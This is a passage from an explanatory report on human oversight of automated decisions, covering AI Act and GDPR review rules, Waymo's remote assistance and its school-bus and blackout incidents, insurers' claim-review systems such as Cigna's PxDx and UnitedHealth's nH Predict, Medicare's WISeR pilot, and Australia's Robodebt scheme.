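| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Every match that someone acts on | Separate confirmation by two competent people | Before the action |
| GDPR, human involvement in the decision | Every significant decision | A real assessment by someone able to change the result | Before the decision takes effect |
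| GDPR, automated under the contract or consent exception | Cases in which the person asks | A real reassessment by someone able to change the result | Usually after the decision |

Firms may still compare the cost of complying with the expected fine. If the firm that bears 10% of the loss makes a million decisions a year, it saves $3.2 million by skipping the required checks. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to exceed $32 million for complying to be cheaper. GDPR fines for violating Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so only a firm with large revenues could face a fine that big.

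The firm's third option is to pay someone five cents per decision to click "approve". This costs $50,000 a year instead of $4 million and covers every decision before it takes effect. It violates the GDPR, but a regulator can find that out only by examining how thorough the reviews are.

### When a required check legitimizes a bad system

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies then create a false sense of security, and governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. Agencies and vendors can also blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

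Suppose a benefits system decides 1% of cases wrongly, or 100 in every 10,000. A legislature would reject the system on its own, but allows it because a caseworker must check every decision. The legislature expects caseworkers to catch 80 of the 100 errors, leaving 20. If they catch only 30, 70 remain. The requirement has prevented 30 errors, but without it the legislature would not have allowed the system that made all 100.

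Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then get to review and approve the justification. This takes time and money, but a government can pay for one good study of a system that makes millions of decisions.

One reply is that a human check can do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can also treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow down a process that moves too fast. They share much of Green's concern, and want lawmakers to say which of these jobs the person has and to provide what the job requires. For instance, an overseer who has to explain a benefit refusal needs time with the applicant, even if the refusal is correct.

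Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased and proposes overseeing them too, with safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms and transparency. These safeguards should help when overseers are careless or have bad incentives, but they may do less about rare errors, which even diligent people often miss.

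Article 14 partly addresses the criticism, since it requires effective oversight and explicitly mentions automation bias. But it only requires that overseers stay aware of the bias, and awareness alone may not make them better at catching errors.

A mediocre check can also be better than none. In the earlier high-stakes task, an error costs $20,000, the error rate is 0.25% and a check costs $12. Even if reviewers catch only 30% of errors, each check prevents an average of $15 of harm. The firm bears too little of the loss to check voluntarily, so a legal requirement is worthwhile if the firm would use the system either way. Green's objection is strongest when a system is approved because human oversight was promised, as may often happen with controversial government algorithms. It is weaker for a private company that needs nobody's permission to automate.

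Lawmakers could reduce the disagreement by requiring firms to show how many errors their reviewers catch. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum detection rate or requires firms to measure the rate, for example by planting errors for reviewers to find.

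## Robots and driverless vehicles

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, gives about half a million paid rides a week in driverless cars. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The agent usually answers within seconds, then takes a request from another car without watching the rest of the ride. Robotaxis look like a clear case of thin oversight, because people see only a tiny share of what the cars do even though an error can kill someone.

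### From the car's request to its decision

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how their remote assistance works. They described similar systems, in which people mostly advise and the vehicle drives. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff advise its driverless trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human trucker.

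Waymo explained the process in the most detail, in its letter to Markey. The car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and may do so even if its software could proceed with confidence. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, to complex ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle.

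While the car waits for an agent's reply, it keeps analyzing the scene, and its software resolves the vast majority of requests before the reply comes. If a reply arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data, then follows the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one Waymo video, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

This is still a human check, but it reverses the usual form of approval, because the person advises and the car decides.

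Tesla's staff have more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey it had used the tool only in training.

Waymo gives its most serious cases, such as collisions and dealings with the police, to a senior team based in the United States. Among the cases that reach a person, those with higher stakes therefore get more expertise, although in a collision the harm has already happened by then.

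### Split-second driving decisions

Remote agents can't check a decision to brake or swerve. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an agent in the United States. At 25 mph, the car covers 11 feet while a signal goes to the agent and back. If the agent takes three seconds to look and reply, it covers another 110 feet.

A Waymo car traveling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb.

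The safety of such decisions has to come from testing before deployment. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, explained in its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) why a good demonstration proves little. A car that crashes once every 1,000 kilometers can complete a demonstration of a few kilometers without crashing. But a ride-hailing car typically drives about 300 kilometers a day, so at that rate a fleet of 100 cars would crash about 30 times a day.

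Road testing alone takes a long time to show that fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the formula used for clean audits, a company needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars do better than that. At four million miles a week, Waymo's pace in February 2026, this takes about 75 weeks, and the company will change the software in the meantime. Developers therefore also need simulations and data on less serious crashes, which are more frequent.

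A flaw missed in testing can affect every car in a fleet at once. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). More remote agents wouldn't necessarily prevent such errors, because a car doesn't send a request for help when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

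### How many cars each agent covers

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, so if its average speed was 25 mph, about 950 cars were moving at any time, or 14 per agent.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or just under 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides. Waymo doesn't publish what the agents earn. Their time would cost 35 cents per ride at the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends for online research participants, or $1.61 at a scientist's $54.90 an hour.

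With an assumed $25 an hour for everyone, Waymo's arrangement compares with two more heavily staffed ones as follows:

| Arrangement | Staff time per ride | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's agents, February 2026 | 1.8 minutes | $0.74 |
| One remote operator per three moving cars | 8 minutes | $3.33 |
| A safety monitor in every moving car | 24 minutes | $10.00 |

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. A safety monitor riding in the car can brake in time to prevent some crashes, which remote staff can't do. But with a monitor in every car, the company pays for as many people as an ordinary taxi firm does.

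Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and the company reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty for the 4,488 vehicles it recalled in November, each would cover about 64 vehicles. Keeping the February ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent would take 105 agents for that fleet and 467 for 20,000 vehicles. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

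Agent time per ride also slightly overstates staffing, because agents cover empty cars too. Nearly half of Waymo’s miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In February, Waymo had one hour of agent time for every 340 miles driven.

Other companies' ratios are harder to compare. Lou said that Pony.ai needs three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations, or one per 33 cars. But his examples were about charging and parking, so the figure may not include remote assistants. It may also count everyone on the payroll, while Waymo counts only those on duty. 刘 (2026) reported in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, and that depreciation makes up about half of its cost per vehicle, which also includes pay for remote and ground staff. Tesla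 didn't give Markey a ratio.

Removing the driver also saves less labor than these ratios suggest, because robotaxis need mechanics, cleaners and other ground staff. Leah Kaplan and colleagues modeled the costs using interviews, direct observation and data from existing taxi companies, and estimated that labor would remain a significant cost. They estimated that switching to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024). For Waymo, halving the number of agents would save about 37 cents per ride at the assumed wage, compared with the $10 it saves by not having a monitor in the car.

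### What the companies told Markey

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said companies' figures aren't comparable.

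Waymo has a point about raw requests, but it could report how many answers changed what a car did, and how many of those answers were wrong. Without such figures, outsiders can't work out the coverage or the detection rate. Motional, another robotaxi developer, published a breakdown of its remote interactions by type. About 90% of them in 2022 helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. The drop suggests that the cars have improved at that task, but it doesn't show whether total interactions have fallen.

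The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote worker:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not disclosed |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not disclosed |
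| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats the wide range of delays as a serious risk and cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car remotely, although its 10 mph limit reduces the danger. When an agent only advises the car, the extra tenth of a second to the Philippines makes little difference because the agent takes seconds to answer. It matters more whether the car detects that the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives.

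Markey also objected that half of Waymo's agents hold Philippine driver's licenses instead of American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. His office found no federal standards for remote assistance. California requires training for remote staff, and an industry group has published a voluntary best-practice guide. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and found that it followed the guide.

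### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus after getting bad advice from a remote agent in Michigan. The car had stopped for the bus and sent the agent a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and none crashed.

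In this case the check caused the error, because the car had correctly stopped and the agent's answer led it to do the wrong thing. The car could reject advice, but that didn't help because the agent had answered the question its software was uncertain about. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has less evidence for rejecting a person's account of what they are detecting.

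The distance to the Philippines can't explain the mistake either, since the agent was in Michigan. The agent may have been careless, had a poor view or misunderstood the question. If the car had waited another 30 seconds while a second agent looked, the extra labor would have cost only about 21 cents at $25 an hour.

Other school-bus violations happened despite a software fix. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of came after Waymo said it had updated every car (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).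 Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) that the important question is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, not whether the assistant counts as a driver. The Austin case supports assessing them together, because a test of the car alone would have recorded a correct stop, and a test of the assistant alone might not have included a bus like this one.

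### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

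829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the cars also got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo had at first declined to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

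At least three of the stalled cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

On a normal day, cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated. A blocked lane in Phoenix doesn't make one in Austin more likely, so busy moments in one city tend to coincide with quiet ones elsewhere, and a shared pool of agents needs little spare capacity. But a blackout makes hundreds of cars in one city send the same request at once.

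This can quickly overwhelm a pool of agents. Suppose ten agents serve 400 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car sends a request once every 40 minutes of driving, so the whole fleet sends about ten a minute. The agents are busy half the time, and the average wait is less than a second.

In a blackout, each car instead sends a request every ten minutes of driving. The fleet therefore sends 40 requests a minute at first, twice what the agents can handle. After ten minutes, about 126 cars are standing still. The backlog then grows more slowly, because stationary cars don't reach new intersections, and it levels off when half of the fleet is waiting. At that point each car waits ten minutes for an answer, even though the agents are working as fast as before.

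Doubling the number of agents or halving the number of requests would cut the average wait to less than a minute. The ten extra agents would cost about $2.2 million a year at $25 an hour and would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo has worked on reducing the requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context so they can send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an alert.

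Stopping the service earlier would also have helped. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the cars began having trouble, and he called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. An earlier suspension would have cost Waymo some fares on a day when the city was advising people to stay home.

Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that poor handling of queued help requests may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering a car at the back of a jam would achieve nothing until the car in front moved. Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or were rejecting the agents' advice. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the queueing explanation better, though the other problems may also have contributed.

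Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane until someone answers may belong in level 3 of the industry's standard automation levels, the category for cars that still rely on a person as a fallback. A level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help. Stopping in a lane may protect the passengers but endanger people waiting for an ambulance.

In such cases, Waymo loses fares and pays to retrieve its cars, but emergency patients and people whose homes are on fire may lose much more. Smith says that police and firefighters effectively subsidize driverless cars by dealing with their problems, and San Francisco officials told Waymo that moving its cars isn't the city's job. The company therefore has less reason to pay for spare agents than the city would like. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote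 assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could, for example, limit how long a car may wait in a traffic lane, and let the company decide whether to hire more people, improve the software or run fewer cars.

### Driverless trucks and other robots

An error by a truck at highway speed can do more damage than one by a taxi in city traffic, but Aurora relies on people for urgent decisions no more than Waymo does. Aurora's remote staff can't steer or brake its trucks. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

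Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, three or four days a week, while May Mobility's work seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Such breaks may matter less for someone who answers requests than for someone on a long watch, since each request calls for attention. Aurora told Markey that it has a program to manage fatigue, but it didn't give the number of trucks per person or the error rate on long shifts.

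Whether remote assistance suits other robots depends largely on how safely they can wait for help. A warehouse arm that can't identify a box can usually stop until someone answers, which loses some time. A delivery drone drains its battery while it hovers, so it needs a safe place to land if the answer is late. A home robot may be able to wait safely while folding laundry but not while holding a hot pan. A company that runs thousands of such robots can share a small pool of remote staff among them, but it risks a backlog if one cause, such as a bad software update, makes them all need help at once.

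### Crash records and staffing

Having few people oversee each vehicle doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. An ordinary taxi driver controls only one car, but can be drunk, tired or distracted.

This is the company's own comparison, and it covers only crashes. It leaves out incidents without a collision, such as delaying an ambulance or illegally passing a school bus. It also doesn't show how much the remote agents contributed. Comparing companies with different staffing levels might help show this, but most haven't disclosed their levels, and some have driven too few miles. Nuro, for example, reported 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents, which supports 95% confidence only that its rate is below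 about one per 570,000 miles.

Adding a monitor to every car could easily cost more than it saves. At $25 an hour and 25 mph, a monitor costs $1 per mile. If a fleet would otherwise have one preventable serious crash every 10 million miles, monitors would cost $10 million per crash even if they prevented every one. They would probably miss many, since watching a car that almost never makes a mistake is much like Mackworth's clock test, in which people watching for rare signals missed more of them as time went on. If monitors prevented half the crashes, each prevented crash would cost $20 million.

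By the checking rule, it can be reasonable for people to monitor little of the ordinary driving, even if the company pays for all the harm, as long as the cars rarely crash. The case for more staff is stronger once a car has sent a request, because the agent knows that something may be wrong, the car can often wait, and another half minute of attention costs cents. In the Austin case, the agent could have used that time to check whether children were getting on a bus.

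## Back-office decisions

An insurance claim, unlike a robotaxi blocking a lane, can usually wait for days, so an office has time to have a person read each one. Whether it does so depends mostly on how many cases arrive, what reviewers cost, and which mistakes the office has to pay for.

When a company receives a supplier's invoice, software can compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record. If all three match, the software schedules the payment without anyone looking at it, which is called an automatic completion. If they don't match, the invoice joins an exception queue, a list of cases waiting for an employee. The company tends to bear the consequences of errors in either direction. It loses money if it pays too much, and if it pays too little, the supplier knows what it is owed and complains.

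Health insurers and benefits agencies use similar queues, but patients and benefit claimants often don't know the rules and may be too ill or poor to fight a wrong decision.

### One request through a Medicare pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states, called WISeR, in which private technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover 13 types of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the process in detail.

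Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient one of these injections. She sends a request by online portal, fax or mail. The company first confirms that the patient, the doctor and the treatment fall within the pilot, and dismisses the request if they don't. Its software and staff then compare the medical records with Medicare's coverage rules.

If the request meets the rules, the company sends an approval that lasts 120 days. If it doesn't seem to, a clinician must review it before the company can refuse. The doctor should have an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. She can also give the injection anyway and appeal once Medicare denies the claim.

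People therefore have to review refusals but not necessarily approvals. Innovaccer (2026), the company that handles Ohio, said it had logged 45,000 cases since May, dismissed about 22% and approved about 80%. If the 80% refers to cases it didn't dismiss, it would have refused about 7,000. If each review took ten minutes, clinicians would need about 1,170 hours to review the refusals, compared with 5,850 hours to review all the cases that weren't dismissed.

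The clinicians' review seems to change many decisions. According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, the Washington Post reported that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% were approved after a physician reviewed the rest. On those figures, physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or about 58%. Some reversals may reflect new records rather than mistakes in the initial refusals.

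Review also takes time. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes a February letter in which CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. A hospital survey published by the Office of Sen. Cantwell found that procedures in Washington State that used to take two weeks to complete were taking four to eight. The companies mostly blamed technical problems and a rushed start, so a shortage of clinicians may not be the main cause. Whatever the cause, patients bear most of the burden of the delay.

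### When reviewing a claim costs more than paying it

In 2014 Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without opening the patient's file. The test cost a few hundred dollars, and for small claims like these it was cheaper to pay than to refuse. Former executives told ProPublica, whose 2023 investigation drew on internal documents, that refusing a claim could also cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor had to review it.

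Cigna already had a system that made refusals cheaper, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). It used a list of tests and the diagnoses that justified them. If a claim's diagnosis wasn't on the list, software flagged it, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the files. PxDx used fixed rules, not machine learning, and in court Cigna (2025) denied that it is an "algorithm". The company says it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

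Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At an assumed $150 an hour for a doctor, each refusal cost five cents to sign. Reading every file for ten minutes would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time doctors over the two months, and cost $25 per claim.

Cigna estimated that adding the nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If an ordinary review cost $300, refusing these claims would have lost money. With a five-cent review, Cigna would keep nearly all of the $135. But even a $25 review would have left $110 per refusal if the doctor agreed with the list. The cost of ordinary review explains why Cigna used to pay these claims, but not why its doctors couldn't spend even a few minutes on each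 file.

A doctor with suitable expertise signed each of these refusals before it took effect, but the reviews lacked depth. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a bill for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

Patients sued in 2023. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed but dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their claims. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. At that point, the court had scheduled the trial to start in November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

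### Nursing care and nH Predict

A wrong refusal does much more harm when someone needs weeks of nursing care. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a statistical tool that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

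The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors. The company disputes this in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it, and that they pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on the tool.

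| | Cigna's PxDx | UnitedHealth's nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Payment for tests and treatments, typically a few hundred dollars each | Continued stay in a nursing facility |
| Technology | Fixed list of rules | Statistical prediction |
| Approval | Automatic if the diagnosis matches | By a nurse or therapist |
| Refusal | By a doctor, in batches | By a physician who reviews the case, according to the company |
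| Time per refusal | 1.2 seconds | Not disclosed |
| Cost per refusal | About five cents at $150 an hour | Not disclosed |

If UnitedHealth's description is accurate, the decision with higher stakes gets far more attention, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But even on the company's account, nH Predict can influence refusals. Coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review, and care can end only after a review. If the tool predicts a short stay, the review may come sooner, even if the physician never sees the prediction.

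Staff also appear to have been under pressure to follow the tool. Potter describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. That gives reviewers a reason, beyond ordinary automation bias, to agree with the prediction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the firm behind it. UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the tool itself contributed.

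The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and oversaw nH Predict and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. These documents may show how independent the reviews were. The case is now a contract dispute over whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

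### Laws that require a clinician

Several states now forbid insurers to let AI refuse care on its own. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists similar laws in Washington, Texas and Arizona. Arizona's law requires more than a signature from the medical director, who has to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

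Requiring a clinician's involvement prevents a system from refusing care on its own, but doctors already signed every refusal from Cigna's system. ProPublica noted that many states required doctors to review medical refusals even then. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. Rubber-stamping is difficult to prove because insurers don't usually publish how long their doctors spend on each case.

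State insurance laws also generally don't apply when employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, even if an insurer processes the claims. Most American workers with employer health insurance are covered this way. Federal rules largely replace state ones for Medicare too, so patients in WISeR depend on the federal requirement for a clinician.

### Why insurers have less reason to check refusals

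An insurer that wrongly pays a $350 claim loses $350. If it wrongly refuses the claim, it keeps $350 that it owed, unless the patient appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. If all of those appeals succeeded and each cost $300 to handle, a wrong refusal would save the insurer $350 at first and later cost it an average of $32.50 in handling and repaid claims.

The insurer's share of the loss is therefore negative, so a check that corrects wrong refusals would cost it money even if the reviewer worked for free. Under these assumptions, wrongly refusing patients costs the insurer less than paying their claims unless more than 54% of them appeal. Lawsuits, regulators and angry customers can change the calculation. So can the type of plan, because an employer that pays the medical bills itself keeps the savings from refusals.

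Appeals are also rare in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, according to figures Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and over 80% of those appeals succeeded, reversing roughly 307,000 refusals, or just under 10% of all refusals.

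The 80% rate among appeals may not hold for all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends better records. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a better estimate. It examined a random sample of 250 refusals from June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of these errors, about 109,000 would have stood.

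The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict has the same problem. It is the share of appeals against refusals that the plaintiffs say patients won, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Two appeals in 1,000 cases reveal little about the other 998. If the 0.2% is right, higher stakes didn't bring more appeals, perhaps because people leaving a nursing facility are often too frail to fight an insurer.

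Insurers have a financial reason to check refusals less than payments, and patients' appeals are too rare to remove it. But refusals don't always get fewer checks. Cigna once paid for nerve tests without any check and spent hundreds of dollars on an ordinary refusal. In WISeR, software can approve a request, but a clinician has to confirm a refusal. If no clinician is available, approving the request is the cheaper option. When Innovaccer's software wasn't ready for the launch, the company told CMS it would approve every request automatically, according to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF.

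Where the law requires a check, the incentive to save money therefore affects how thorough the check is more than how many decisions are checked. This is a particular concern in WISeR because the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards besides the clinician's review. Companies don't keep the payment if the refusal is overturned, and they earn less if their accuracy is poor or their decisions are slow. CMS also audits their decisions and can remove them from the pilot.

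Suppose a company earns $100 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. If one refusal in ten is overturned, as in Medicare Advantage, it keeps an average of $90 per refusal. EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, which leaves at least $81. Resubmissions deter refusals more, because the company must pay to review each one. Three resubmissions that each take $30 of a clinician's time would use up the $90. A doctor's office with staff to handle paperwork is more likely to keep resubmitting than a patient is.

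EFF's records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer later approved about 80%. The requests may have differed between states, but such a large gap between companies applying Medicare's coverage rules deserves an audit. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the share of refusals that were appealed and overturned. The pilot's future is uncertain. In July the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it, and the law that funds the government expires on December 11.

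### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency drops the human check on decisions against people. The government had long compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients reported. When the two disagreed, an employee investigated and could ask employers for pay records. From 2015 the government replaced most of this work with a simple calculation, which it soon automated without machine learning.

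The calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and calculate that she had been overpaid. Recipients then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the system treated the average as their real income and issued a debt.

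Employees had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. It cost little to run because it left the investigating to the people accused of owing money. Errors also brought in money, since many people paid debts they didn't owe. Tribunals ruled against the method in individual cases, but the government generally didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the method and the scheme continued.

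The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Officials had received legal advice before the launch that the averaging method might need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. The Commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

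The government eventually admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Commission reported that the scheme saved about A$406 million instead of the expected A$4.8 billion and cost A$971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. Removing the checks left even the government worse off, but this became clear only after a class action let the victims challenge the scheme together.

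Robodebt's main flaw was its rule, so a caseworker told to apply the same averages would have issued the same debts. The old check worked because employees could look for evidence the software didn't have. An audit of even 100 debts against real payslips would probably have exposed the problem before the government sent hundreds of thousands of letters.

### Removing checks in stages

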